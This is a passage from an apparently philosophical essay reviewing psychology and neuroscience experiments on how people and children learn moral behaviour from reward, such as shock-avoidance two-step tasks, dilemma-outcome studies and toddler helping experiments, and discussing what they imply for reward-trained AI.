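An ω of 1 describes a pure planner, and an ω of 0 describes someone who relies only on stored values. In Ana's case, if a shock counts as −1 and both zones have brought shocks half the time, every value starts at −0.5. For simplicity, each zone has a single value rather than one for each picture. With a learning rate of 0.2, the shock lowers the yellow zone's value to −0.6. Model-free learning also lowers A to −0.6 but leaves B unchanged. Model-based learning recalculates the values of both images. A is now worth 0.7 ×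 (−0.5) + 0.3 × (−0.6) = −0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × (−0.5) + 0.7 × (−0.6) = −0.57.

| Learner | Value of A | Value of B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (ω = 0) | −0.60 | −0.50 | B |
| Model-based (ω = 1) | −0.53 | −0.57 | A |
| Mixed, ω = 0.55 | −0.56 | −0.54 | B |
| Mixed, ω = 0.45 | −0.57 | −0.53 | B |

The mixed learners in the table have the average weights that Lockwood and colleagues found when people chose for themselves (0.55) and for a stranger (0.45). Under the softmax formula with β = 3, this difference barely changes Ana's choices. She would stay with A about 48 per cent of the time with the first weight and 47 per cent with the second, a gap that would take a great many choices to detect.

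### Shocks for oneself and for a stranger

Lockwood and colleagues analysed 9,792 choices that 36 people made while lying in a brain scanner. Each person did half the trials for themselves and half for the stranger, whom they had met only by waving a gloved hand from the other side of a door. Nobody received shocks during the scan. The experimenters told the volunteers that each recipient would get a tenth of the accumulated shocks afterwards, at a strength the recipient had rated 8 for pain.

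People used both planning and stored values, whether the shocks went to themselves or to the stranger. But a shock to the stranger affected their next choice more than a shock to themselves did, whichever kind of transition came before it (p = 0.027, d = −0.39). The difference was 0.39 standard deviations, between what psychologists usually call small and medium.

The difference arose entirely after shocks, when people were more likely to abandon a choice that had hurt the stranger than one that had hurt themselves. After a trial without a shock, they repeated their choice equally often for both recipients. This counts against the idea that people simply paid less attention to the stranger, since inattention should have made them react less to the stranger's shocks.

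People were more model-free for the stranger without being measurably less model-based. This is possible because ω is a share, which can fall either because stored values gain influence or because planning loses it. If planning has a weight of 1 for both recipients, for example, raising the weight of stored values from 0.82 to 1.22 lowers ω from 0.55 to 0.45. In a separate regression analysis that estimated the two influences independently, only the model-free one differed between recipients. The data were about five times as likely if planning was the same for both recipients as if it differed. The computational model that produced the ω figures could not have shown a change in only one influence, because it used the same β for both recipients, so any weight gained by stored values meant an equal loss for planning.

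Relying on stored values did not increase the harm to the stranger. In simulations, pure planning and pure model-free learning led to about the same number of shocks. The volunteers also protected the stranger as well as they protected themselves.

Brain scans showed that activity in the ventral striatum, a region that often tracks reward prediction errors, followed prediction errors similarly for shocks to the volunteer and to the stranger. But in a cluster in the thalamus that extended into the caudate, activity rose when the stranger unexpectedly escaped a shock and fell when the volunteer unexpectedly escaped one. The subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, which earlier studies had linked to learning on other people's behalf, was more active when volunteers repeated a choice that had just spared the stranger than when they abandoned it.

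These findings suggest that the brain tracks whom an outcome affects. They are weaker evidence that it has a separate model-free system, because model-free and model-based prediction errors are highly correlated in this task, and earlier work found both in the ventral striatum.

### Similar experiments with rewards

The behavioural effect is modest and the sample is small. Lockwood and colleagues calculated that 33 people would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, but the effect they found was smaller. If its true size is 0.39, a study of 36 people would detect it only about six times in ten.

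No one seems to have published a direct replication with shocks. The closest experiments use money or points, and their results differ. In *Prosocial learning*, Navidi, Saeedpour and colleagues (2023) had 36 people earn money for themselves or for a partner who sat about a metre away and evaluated their play. People planned as much for their partner as for themselves. Model-free control differed slightly (p = 0.01), but Navidi and colleagues disregarded this because the players relied mostly on planning. Being watched may have made people try harder.

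Huang, Du and Zhen (2026), in *Deciding for others diminishes model-based decision-making but depends on individual prosociality*, tested 92 people, who earned rewards for themselves or for an anonymous future participant. The researchers estimated the planning and model-free weights separately. The planning weight was 0.37 when people chose for themselves and 0.24 when they chose for someone else, while the model-free weight was about the same in both cases. People also updated their stored values more slowly when choosing for the other person, and earned less for that person than for themselves.

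In both the shock experiment and the reward experiment by Huang and colleagues, people relied more on stored values relative to planning when someone else was affected, but apparently for different reasons. Stored values gained influence in the shock experiment, whereas the shift in the reward experiment came from planning losing influence. Huang and colleagues think people were unwilling to make the mental effort for a stranger, and the drop in planning was smaller among people who generally give more weight to others' interests. Unlike in Lockwood's task, planning led to better outcomes in theirs, so people who skipped it were giving up some of the other person's reward. People may react especially strongly to having hurt someone, but showing this would take an experiment with both shocks and rewards.

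### Links with moral judgment

Cushman's theory is that people reject harmful acts partly because of stored values. If so, people who learn in a more model-free way should be more opposed to harming one person to save several. Lockwood and colleagues found this pattern when they asked their volunteers whether they agreed with statements such as that it is right to harm an innocent person if this is necessary to help several others. Those who disagreed more strongly tended to be more model-free when learning for the stranger (a correlation of 0.37).

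Another of their results fits the theory less well. The volunteers judged how wrong 23 violent acts would be, and the researchers worked out whether each person's judgments followed the suffering an act would cause or how unpleasant it would be to perform. People whose judgments followed the suffering were quicker to drop a choice that had hurt the stranger, while sensitivity to the act had no significant link with model-free learning. On Cushman's account, model-free learners should instead be the ones who care about the act.

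Lockwood and colleagues suggest that this is because model-free learning in their task meant reacting immediately to someone's pain. People had learned the values only minutes earlier, from real harm. The theory's explanation of why people dislike stage violence, by contrast, depends on values built up over years. All these correlations were exploratory, and with so few participants, some could easily be due to chance.

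Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) used much larger samples in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*. In four of their studies, a total of 1,096 people did a two-step task and answered 20 moral dilemmas some months later. In two of these studies, the task was about travelling to planets to collect treasure. In the other two, participants opened doors to rooms where they pressed buttons that gave painful shocks to imaginary people, and saw a photograph of a face in corresponding pain.

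Like Reynolds and Conway, Patil and colleagues separately measured people's leanings towards the best outcome and against causing harm. They pooled the two-step results with those from a fifth study, which used questionnaires and reasoning tests. Overall, people who planned or reasoned more leaned further towards cost-benefit reasoning, weighing the expected good and bad results even when this conflicted with a moral rule. The link was significant for only some of the individual measures, and they say the data "modestly" support the prediction about model-based learning.

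They found no overall link between these measures and the leaning against harm. This counts against the idea that model-free learning produces that leaning, since people who rely less on planning in the two-step task rely more on stored values. But the result is not decisive, because ω measures how much a person relies on stored values, not what those values are. Two people could rely on them equally even if one has learned a strong aversion to hurting people and the other a weak one.

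Patil's results also suggest another explanation for Lockwood's correlation. Someone might reject sacrificing one person for several because they are strongly averse to harm or because they give little weight to the people who would be saved, and Lockwood's questionnaire doesn't distinguish the two. If model-free learners are mainly people who do less cost-benefit reasoning, both sets of results make sense without any special aversion to harm. The tendency to rely on model-free learning may not even be specific to harm. *Proselfs depend more on model-based than model-free learning* (2023) found that more prosocial students relied more on model-free learning even in a task that affected nobody else.

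Reasoning doesn't always favour the best overall outcome, though, because people can also reason their way to a rule. Patil and colleagues mention a 2019 study in which people who were good at logical syllogisms were more inclined both to choose the best outcome and to avoid causing harm.

### What the volunteers already cared about

The volunteers already believed that hurting a stranger is bad when the experiment began, and they learned only which symbols led to a shock. When Lockwood and colleagues asked how they felt about the shocks, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), they rated their own shocks 3.38 on average and the stranger's 3.30.

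The volunteers were like the boy in the earlier example who finds his sister's crying unpleasant in itself. Another person's pain was already part of their reward function, and reinforcement taught them how to avoid causing it. This helps the parity reply, because the stranger's pain was both the punishment that drove the learning and the moral reason to avoid certain choices. At least in this case, learning from reward meant learning to follow the moral reason.

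But the experiment doesn't show where the concern for strangers came from. If people are born with it, or acquire it through sympathy, reinforcement only helps them act on a moral sensitivity they already have. The parity reply works only if reinforcement produced some of that sensitivity.

A model-free learner can care about the right thing and still draw the wrong lesson from a harm. When Ana stops choosing image A after a rare transition, she does so because someone was hurt. That is a real reason to avoid a choice, but she applies it to the wrong one, because A is still safer.

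### Planning with the wrong map

A more basic objection is that people who look model-free in the two-step task may be planning with a mistaken idea of how the task works. Suppose Ana wrongly believes that each image will lead wherever it led last time. If A takes her to the yellow zone and a shock follows, she expects A to lead to yellow again, so she chooses B to avoid it. If no shock follows, she expects A to take her back to a safe place, so she chooses A again. In all four cases in the table of transitions, she plans her choice but does what a model-free learner would do.

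Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) report in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that many participants misunderstand the task in important ways. When they gave people more detailed instructions, choices became mainly model-based, with little if any simple model-free influence. Their 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, describes two versions of the task, one about magic carpets and one about spaceships, each with a story that explained the rare transitions. The groups were small, with 21 and 24 people.

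The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare showed in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) that fairly small changes to the task's design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning.

Lockwood and colleagues respond that their computational model fitted people's choices equally well for both recipients, so people don't seem to have been more confused on the stranger's trials. This helps only a little, since a model can fit two sets of choices equally well and be wrong about both. A better defence is that the task was the same for both recipients, so a misunderstanding that affected all of a person's choices equally would not explain why they treated the stranger's shocks differently. The objection works only if people planned with a different model of the task when someone else was at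 risk, perhaps because guilt led them to blame their own choice for a chance event. The experiment can't rule that out, and Lockwood and colleagues accept that people may have used something slightly more complex than pure model-free learning.

There is also less evidence for two separate systems when people avoid pain than when they seek rewards, as Wang, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning*.

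The parity reply could still hold if Feher da Silva and Hare are right, because planners also learn from rewards and punishments. Cushman's theory would be weakened more, because the two-step task was among the best evidence that people store values for acts.

### Habits without value

Other researchers accept that people form habits but doubt that habits consist of stored values. In 2019, Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig proposed that a habit grows stronger each time a person repeats an act in a given situation, regardless of the outcome. A simple version of the rule is H ← H + α(1 − H), where H is the strength of the habit, updated each time the person performs the act. If α = 0.2 and the boy walks away from three quarrels, his habit of walking away grows from 0 to 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, whether or not anyone praises him. This would also explain why an overtrained rat keeps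 pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, because its habit stores no value that a change in appetite could affect.

Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues found a possible mechanism in mice (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). The mice heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones and had to go left or right for a reward. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded to the animals' movements and not to the reward. The response shrank as a movement became more predictable from the sound, grew again when an unfamiliar sound replaced the usual one, and did not change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers triggered dopamine there as a mouse chose, the mouse became more likely to make the same choice after similar sounds later.

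This signal alone could not teach the task. In a computer model, a learner with only the value-free system kept choosing at random because it merely repeated its past choices. A reward-based system had to find the right responses first, and the value-free system then strengthened them and gradually took over. Similarly, switching off neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect on mice early in training but a growing effect as they became skilled.

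Dopamine may also help animals learn things unrelated to reward. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked mistakes in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards. So finding a dopamine prediction error in someone's brain would not by itself show that they were learning from reward.

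If human moral habits work like those of the mice, reward has a less direct role than the parity reply's first premise suggests. Praise might get a child to start returning lost toys, and repetition might then maintain the habit after the praise stops. But repetition can't easily explain why people felt distressed when they drew a rubber knife across someone's throat. Under the value-free rule, a person has no habit of doing something they have never done, which makes them unlikely to do it but doesn't explain why doing it would upset them.

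## Learning from how moral choices turn out

In the shock experiment, people learned which images led to pain, but they never had to decide whether to harm one person for the sake of several. So, as Ayars had complained, nobody had yet shown that people's histories shape their judgments about such cases. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025) tested this directly in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*. In four experiments with a total of 2,328 people, they assigned different histories at random and looked at whether the participants came to decide differently.

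### Thirteen dilemmas

Each volunteer worked through 13 dilemmas, adapted from historical events, in which a moral rule favoured one option and cost-benefit reasoning favoured the other. In one, a ferry is sinking in 1987 and the volunteer is halfway up a rope ladder. Just below, a man frozen by fear or cold is blocking everyone behind him. If the volunteer pushes him off, he will probably die, but the others can climb out. If the volunteer doesn't, many of them will probably drown.

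The volunteer rated how morally right it would be to push the man, decided whether to do it, and then read what happened. This depended on the choice and on which of two groups the volunteer was in:

| Group | Pushes the man | Leaves him there |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit group | He dies and the others escape | He keeps blocking the ladder and they all die |
| Rule group | The ladder falls with him and they all die | He slips and dies, and the others escape |

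The two good outcomes had the same number of deaths, as did the two bad ones, and the groups differed only in which choice led to a good outcome. In all 13 dilemmas, this was breaking the rule for the cost-benefit group and keeping it for the rule group. After reading each outcome, people rated how good or bad it was and went on to a different dilemma.

In the first experiment, with 387 people, the share choosing the cost-benefit option rose from 51.8 per cent in the first dilemma to 68.2 per cent in the last among the cost-benefit group, and fell from 55.7 to 44.3 per cent among the rule group. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire on sacrificial harm, similar to the one Lockwood's volunteers had answered. The cost-benefit group scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the rule group on willingness to harm one person to help several, and the differences in the next two experiments were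 0.42 and 0.52. Psychologists usually treat these scores as a stable trait, but about twenty minutes of reading changed them.

Participants' choices shifted more than their ratings of how morally right each act was. The shift in ratings was statistically significant only in the cost-benefit group in the first experiment and in neither group in the second, although an analysis across the experiments found an overall effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people thought the question was about the act itself, regardless of its outcome.

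### Acts or strategies

In Cushman's and Crockett's theories, reward attaches value to fairly specific acts, such as pushing. That can't easily explain these results, because the dilemmas had so little in common. Having pushed a man off a ladder doesn't help someone decide whether to buy stolen records to convict tax evaders. Maier and colleagues propose that people also learn about decision strategies, which they call metacognitive moral learning. If cost-benefit reasoning led to a choice that turned out well, people rely on it more next time, even if the next choice involves completely different acts.

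Suppose a volunteer called Ben is in the cost-benefit group. He pushes the man, the others escape, and he rates the outcome at 60 out of 100, which the model treats as a reward of 0.6. If he started with no expectations and his learning rate is 0.2, the value of whatever he credits for the outcome rises by 0.12. What he credits affects his choice in other dilemmas. In one, a vet who experiments on animals to develop vaccines is deciding whether to quit. The rule against killing animals favours quitting, while cost-benefit reasoning favours staying, because the vaccines could save many more animals than the research harms. Ben is now more likely to stay if he credited cost-benefit reasoning, but more likely to quit if he credited going ahead with whatever act the question proposes.

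The proposed act was the cost-benefit option in eight dilemmas and the rule option in five, so the researchers could tell these two kinds of learner apart. They fitted models of both, along with models of people who learned nothing. The table gives the estimated percentage of people whom each kind of model described best:

| Experiment | Group | Learned about strategies | Learned about acting or not acting | Learned nothing |
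|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cost-benefit | 89.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 2 | Rule | 27.9 | 67.3 | 4.8 |
| 3 | Cost-benefit | 92.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Rule | 35.8 | 60.8 | 3.4 |
| 4 | Cost-benefit | 85.5 | 11.1 | 3.3 |
| 4 | Rule | 41.9 | 53.5 | 4.6 |

Maier and colleagues think the groups differ because cost-benefit reasoning is a single strategy, whereas there are many moral rules. Someone who learns from the ferry dilemma that following "do not kill" works out well has learned nothing that applies to a dilemma about fraud. This explanation is plausible, but they haven't yet tested it by using the same rule in every dilemma.

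The rival model was also weak because it grouped pushing a man and quitting a job together as "doing something", a simplification that Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Cushman's theory concerns narrower acts, and this experiment could hardly have detected learning about those, since each came up only once. The results show that people can learn about something broader than an act, but they don't rule out that people also learn about acts.

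Each kind of learning came in two versions. The model-free version was Q-learning, with the same update rule as for the boy's scoldings. The model-based version was Bayesian and counted how often each strategy had ended well. If Ben begins as though he had seen cost-benefit reasoning succeed twice and fail twice, he puts its chance of success at 2/4, or 50 per cent. After the ferry this becomes 3/5, or 60 per cent, and after five successes in a row it would be 7/9, or about 78 per cent.

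The Bayesian version fitted most people better than Q-learning did. But it keeps a tally of how often a strategy ends well, which is not very different from a stored value and doesn't record why the strategy works. The two versions also used different inputs, since Q-learning used people's ratings of how good each outcome was, while the Bayesian version counted only whether it was good or bad. Maier and colleagues say they did not design the experiments to distinguish the two versions.

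Another test, in the second experiment, bears more directly on Cushman's theory. After the dilemmas, people imagined acting in a play and pulling the trigger of a fake gun in someone's face. If bad outcomes had attached negative values to breaking the rule against harm, the rule group should have found this more upsetting. The groups barely differed (0.06 standard deviations). A few imagined disasters might be too little to change an aversion people have had since childhood. Still, the experiment changed people's choices without measurably changing the kind of aversion Cushman thought was behind them.

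### Donations

People who have just watched rule-breaking succeed 13 times may guess what the experimenters are looking for. When asked, most didn't seem to have noticed the pattern. But good outcomes appeared in green and bad ones in red, which made it fairly clear how people were meant to interpret them.

To test whether the learning affected real decisions, Maier and colleagues asked people in the second experiment to divide £200 between two charities, knowing that one randomly chosen person's decision would be carried out. One charity promotes trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers to speed up vaccine research, and the other funds conventional medical research. The cost-benefit group gave the first charity £97.70 on average and the rule group gave it £86.73, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The third experiment, with more than twice as many people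 and three such decisions, showed no significant difference overall. The effect was clear only among people whose earlier choices suggested that they had learned about strategies.

In the fourth experiment, people did the dilemmas in a study run from the University of California, Los Angeles. About two hours later, on average, 727 of them filled in the questionnaires and made the donations in what looked like an unrelated study from University College London. Those who had learned about strategies again differed by group in both their stated convictions and their donations. Maier and colleagues conclude that these differences can't be explained by participants guessing what the experimenters wanted.

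That conclusion is a little too strong, because the researchers had decided in advance to test for an effect only among strategy learners, whom they identified from choices made during the dilemmas. Someone who already favoured cost-benefit reasoning would look like a learner in the cost-benefit group, but in the rule group they would keep making choices that ended badly and look like someone who hadn't learned. So the "learners" in the two groups may have differed before the experiment began. The questionnaire results from the first three experiments avoid this problem because they include everyone, but participants answered the questionnaire within the same study and could have guessed its purpose.

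Even so, Ayars's complaint no longer holds in its general form. Maier and colleagues randomly assigned people different learning histories, and those people then made different choices and expressed different convictions. The experiment doesn't show whether childhood histories explain why most people condemn pushing the man off the footbridge. The assigned histories lasted minutes, and nobody has published a test of whether their effects last longer than a day.

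### The runaway wagon

Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning*, made a better attempt to separate the two kinds of learning. They built the two-step task around a dilemma, so the first choice was a moral one rather than a choice between abstract images.

The 130 participants imagined working for a railway and having to send a runaway wagon full of explosives and dangerous pathogens left or right at a junction. On the left was a reservoir, where an explosion would give about 100 people a disease that kills around 2 per cent of those infected. On the right was a track that the authorities had closed, where a colleague was working and might be killed. Cost-benefit reasoning favours the closed track, with one likely death against two, but the rules against killing and against disobeying the closure favour the reservoir.

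Either choice could end well, because the wagon might stay intact or the colleague might get out of the way, and the chances of this drifted over the 125 trials. On 30 per cent of trials, a computer error sent the wagon down the track that the person had not chosen. These errors were the rare transitions. The researchers then looked at how often people repeated their previous choice:

| Where the wagon went | After a good outcome | After a bad outcome |
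|---|---|---|
| Where the person sent it | 90.2% | 87.0% |
| The other way | 88.6% | 88.7% |

As in the shock experiment, model-free learners and planners react the same way after common transitions (first row) and in opposite ways after rare ones (second row). In someone who does both, the two tendencies add up in the first row and cancel out in the second, as the table shows. In the computational model, the average weight on planning was 45 per cent.

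The effects were very small, though, with odds ratios of 1.08 for model-free learning and 1.09 for model-based learning, where 1 means no effect. People repeated their previous choice almost nine times in ten whatever had happened, so most of their choices had little to do with the last outcome. They may have had a settled view about the dilemma, or they may have got used to pressing the same key.

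Feher da Silva and Hare found that people who look model-free have often misunderstood the two-step task, a problem the wagon task partly addresses. The computer error gave participants an easily understood reason for the rare transitions, they had 30 practice trials, and the researchers excluded anyone who twice failed a test of the instructions. Some model-free influence remained, but the evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.023).

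The task can't show that people learned about moral strategies, because it used only one dilemma. "Rely on cost-benefit reasoning", "send it towards the colleague" and "press the key for right" all led to the same choice. Tahmasebi and colleagues accept that people may have learned only about the specific act. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the earlier experiments, and are working on a version with several dilemmas.

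### Saving the group with more circles

In the ferry and wagon dilemmas, the feedback described the stakes of a choice, such as whether people lived or died. Kusev, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, tried feedback unrelated to anyone's welfare. In their scenario, kidnappers are holding two groups of strangers and will release only the group the participant chooses. Participants saw each group as a picture of a die, with small silhouettes of the hostages inside the die's circles. Both groups had the same number of people, but one was spread over more circles.

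After each choice, participants found out whether they had been "correct". For some, the correct answer was always the die with more circles, and for others it was the one with fewer. They learned their rule easily. Across the 30 training trials, people learning to choose fewer circles followed the rule 94 per cent of the time, and kept to it in 20 further trials without feedback.

In a second experiment, with 240 people, the groups in the final trials were no longer the same size. When following the rule meant saving the smaller group, people who had learned it saved the larger group in about two thirds of their choices. Kusev and colleagues conclude that a well-established concern for saving more lives overrides a recently learned rule.

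Training on an arbitrary rule led people to choose the smaller group much more often than people who had received no feedback, who saved the larger group 85 to 89 per cent of the time. The more consistently people had learned the rule, the less likely they were to save the larger group (correlations of −0.63 and −0.71). Trained people also varied far more in their scores than untrained people, which suggests that some dropped the rule almost completely while others kept following it.

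The number of circles correlated with reward but had no moral significance, yet some adults kept following it when that meant letting more people die. Critics of reward-trained AI fear that a machine will do the same. The comparison has limits, because the hostages were imaginary and people may have thought they were playing a game whose rules the experimenters had set. The groups were also equal in size during training, so following the feedback did not mean more deaths. Once there was a moral reason to depart from the rule, most choices did. No feedback in the experiment had favoured saving more people, so the participants already cared about that when they arrived.

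### What the learning takes for granted

In the theory of Maier and colleagues, the reward is the person's own moral evaluation of how a decision turned out, unlike a scolding, which comes from someone else. The 0.6 that changed Ben's next choice came from his own judgment that it was good the passengers had escaped. If he hadn't cared whether they lived, he would have rated the outcome at 0, and the prediction error would have been 0 too. He therefore needs some moral standard before he can learn in this way.

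The theory can explain how people come to rely on one way of deciding over another, given what they already care about. Two people who care equally about drowning passengers might disagree about breaking rules because one has seen it work and the other has seen it backfire. Maier and colleagues suggest that even some people who insist on rules regardless of the consequences may have learned to do so from consequences. But the theory doesn't explain why the passengers' deaths count as bad.

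Ben may have learned only that bold plans tend to succeed in this series of stories, without changing his moral views. Similarly, a doctor who stops prescribing a drug because her patients get worse has learned something about the drug but cares about their health as much as before. The second experiment supports this reading to some extent, since people in each group expected the strategy that had worked for them to bring better results in new dilemmas. The questionnaire on sacrificial harm fits it less well. The groups answered differently even when a statement stipulated that harming one person was necessary to help several, although beliefs about how often such plans succeed should make little difference there. Either some of their values had shifted, or they didn't fully accept that premise.

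The researchers also measured something narrower than the theory describes. According to the theory, people learn from their evaluation of the decision, which can depend on the act as well as its results, but participants rated only how good or bad the outcome was. Someone might rate the passengers' escape at 80 and still think it was wrong to push the man. That decision would count as a success in the model but might count as a moral failure under the theory. When Maier and colleagues asked, only 61 per cent of people agreed that the outcomes were a good reflection of whether they had made the right decision.

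For similar reasons, one should be careful with their suggestion that at most 5 per cent of people would stick to moral rules however badly this turned out. The figure comes from the small share of people whom the no-learning models described best. We can't learn much about this from the rule group, because rules never failed there. In the cost-benefit group of the first experiment, nearly a third of people still chose the rule in the last dilemma, after as many as 12 chances to see rules fail. Some may have been slow or inconsistent learners, but others may have thought the results were irrelevant.

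These findings give the parity reply a reasonable human example for its origin claim. Reinforcement changed how people made moral decisions, and the reinforcement was often that others had lived or died, which is clearly a moral reason. The findings support the mechanism claim less, because Ben scores his own results by a standard he already holds, whereas in RLHF the score ultimately comes from human raters. People also learn from other people's verdicts. In *Social Learning Shapes Moral Strategy Selection*, Calcott and Cushman (2025) found that information about others' judgments shifted people's moral strategies, and that a model in which it changed their underlying values fitted better than one in which it only swayed their choices temporarily. That is closer to a chatbot's position, but these people too had moral values before anyone influenced them.

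People can also apply a moral standard selectively. Spiteri and Lieder (2024), in *Selective attention can bias moral learning from consequences*, asked people to imagine running a company and dividing an unexpected $100,000 profit between a malaria charity and a pension fund for themselves and their employees. The researchers then described the results, stressing either the employees' retirement or the children whose lives the charity had saved, and asked people to divide another $200,000. Both groups had given the charity about 30 per cent the first time. The second time, those who had read about the children gave 36 per cent, and those who had read about the employees gave 27 per cent. People may therefore learn different lessons from the results of a decision depending on whose welfare they attend to. But the description of the children also told people how many lives their money had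 saved, and that information alone might lead someone to give more, without any reinforcement.

Reinforcement might have produced the standard itself earlier. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* explores this with simulated agents that learn how much weight to give to other people's welfare. An agent gives someone's welfare more weight when considering it leads to better results than expected, and less when the results are worse. In simulated markets, which rewarded cooperating with strangers, agents learned to give strangers' welfare more weight than in environments that rewarded exploiting them. The simulations reproduced two real patterns linking markets to generosity, one in how much people share with a stranger across small-scale societies and the other in how often people return lost letters across 188 Italian municipalities.

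This shows that reward could produce such differences, but not that it did in those societies or towns. If it did, people learned to consider strangers because they were rewarded for it, and kept doing so even without a reward, as when they post a stranger's lost letter.

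## How children learn to help and not to harm

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, found that rewarding small children for helping can make them less helpful. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people learn to care about others through reward.

### Rewarding toddlers for helping

In their experiment, 36 German toddlers watched a woman at a desk drop something, such as a marker or a paper ball, and strain to reach it. A child could help by picking it up and handing it over. The woman gave 12 of the children a toy cube each time they helped, saying "For this, you get a cube." The children could use the cubes to make a machine jingle. The woman thanked and praised another 12 children, and she took the object from the remaining 12 without responding to them.

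Once a child had helped five times, the woman stopped giving out cubes and praise and went on dropping things, nine times in all. The researchers had also put a musical toy in the far corner, so the children now had to stop playing in order to help.

| Woman's earlier response to help | How often the children helped later |
|---|---|
| A toy cube | 53% |
| Praise | 81% |
| No response | 89% |

The children who had received cubes helped significantly less than the other two groups. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. When people get a reward for something they already wanted to do, they may start to see the activity as a way to get the reward, and lose interest when the reward stops.

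With only 12 children in each group, the percentages are rough. The experiment also selected for willing helpers, because only children who helped at least five times went on to the second part. Warneken and Tomasello accept that rewards might be useful for children who have little inclination to help. The cubes also did little to make the children selfish, since 34 of the 36 went on helping at least some of the time.

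Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, studied sharing that required children to give something up. In two studies with 48 children each, a child and a puppet pulled on a rope together to release four marbles, and the child got three of them. Children who gave one to the puppet received a small gift, praise or neither. When the gifts stopped, the children who had been getting them shared fewer marbles than the others. They were also less willing to share dice that an adult had handed out unequally, although nobody had rewarded them for sharing dice. They shared dice only once in 96 opportunities, though few children in the other groups shared them either.

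In the first study the puppet gave the gifts and then refused to give any more, so the children may have been retaliating. In the second study an adult gave the gifts instead, and the effect on marbles was weaker and not quite significant in that study on its own (p = 0.075). The gifts also no longer affected how many of their six stickers the children gave away, though children who had received gifts needed more prompting.

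No laboratory seems to have published a direct replication of the toddler experiment. The closest study is an undergraduate thesis by Zapata Ramírez (2024), *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, which tested 51 four-year-olds in Medellín and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This doesn't settle much, because only two children in the original experiment stopped helping completely.

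Rewards can increase helping while they are on offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after an adult promised them a reward. The effect of rewards may also depend on a child's upbringing. When Richard Fabes and colleagues rewarded schoolchildren for helping in 1989, later helping fell mainly among children whose mothers approved of using rewards.

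### Is helping its own reward?

These results are a problem for a simple reward account. Suppose helping starts with a value of 0 and a cube is worth 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, five cubes raise the value to about 0.67. When the cubes stop, the value falls towards 0 but not below it, so the children who got cubes should still help at least as much as those who got nothing. The account also doesn't explain why the children who got nothing helped at all.

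Children may find helping rewarding in itself. Aknin, Hamlin and Dunn (2012), in *Giving Leads to Happiness in Young Children*, found that toddlers looked happier when giving treats away than when receiving them. In a larger experiment, Enda Tan and colleagues studied 134 toddlers (Dolan, 2026, *Toddlers are happier giving treats to others than receiving them, study finds*). The toddlers looked happier when an adult asked them to give a toy monkey a treat than when the adult asked them to keep one, so they weren't just enjoying following instructions. *Happy Little Benefactor* reports similar results for Dutch and Chinese children. Among the Chinese preschoolers, though, the effect of sharing disappeared once the researchers controlled for how happy the experimenter looked.

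This explains why toddlers help without a reward. If handing back a marker feels half as good as getting a cube, the value of helping will settle at 0.5 without any cubes. But it doesn't explain why cubes made children help less. Five cubes would raise the value from 0.5 to about 1.17, and once the cubes stopped, it would fall back toward 0.5 but not below it.

To explain the drop, a reward theorist has to add an assumption, perhaps that missing an expected cube feels as bad as getting one felt good. Each unrewarded act of helping would then count as −0.5, and by the third, the value of helping would have fallen to about 0.36, lower than for the children who never had a cube. On this account, rewarded children should start out keen and lose interest over several trials. Ulber and colleagues found no significant change in sharing from one trial to the next, although with only three trials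 per task they could have missed one. The other possibility, the overjustification theory, is that the reward changes what children think helping is for, and nothing in the update rule corresponds to that change.

Children may enjoy different things about helping at different ages. In *Evidence for a developmental shift in the motivation underlying helping*, Hepach, Engelmann and colleagues (2023) used a motion-sensing camera to measure how upright children held themselves, since people tend to stand taller when they are pleased. An adult with one arm in a sling dropped something she needed, and either the child handed it to her or another adult got there first. Two-year-olds seemed equally pleased either way. Five-year-olds were more pleased when they had handed it over themselves, especially with an audience. Hepach and colleagues conclude that two-year-olds want the person to get help,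 while five-year-olds also want the credit. This doesn't fit perfectly with Tan's experiment, in which even younger children enjoyed giving a treat more than watching someone else give one.

If Hepach and colleagues are right, two-year-olds find it rewarding when someone in need gets help, and getting that person help is also the moral reason to act. This supports the parity reply's second premise, that people can learn from reward to respond to moral reasons. But it casts some doubt on the first premise, because the children seem to have had this concern before anyone rewarded them for acting on it.

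Warneken and Tomasello argue that children start helping at about 14 months, before they have had much chance to be rewarded for it. They may underestimate how much reward children get at home, since many parents encourage and praise helping from around the first birthday. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* notes that theorists now tend to think social experience contributes to early helping, even if praise isn't necessary for it. Ulber and colleagues say their experiments can't show whether children have the motive to share from the beginning or acquire it in their first three years.

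### A victim's distress as punishment

The best-known proposal about where concern about harm comes from is James Blair's. Blair started from animal behavior. A dog losing a fight may bare its throat, and the stronger dog will usually stop attacking. In 1995 Blair proposed that people have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which makes them draw back when they see a sad face or hear someone cry. Cushman and colleagues drew on this proposal to explain the aversion to pretend violence.

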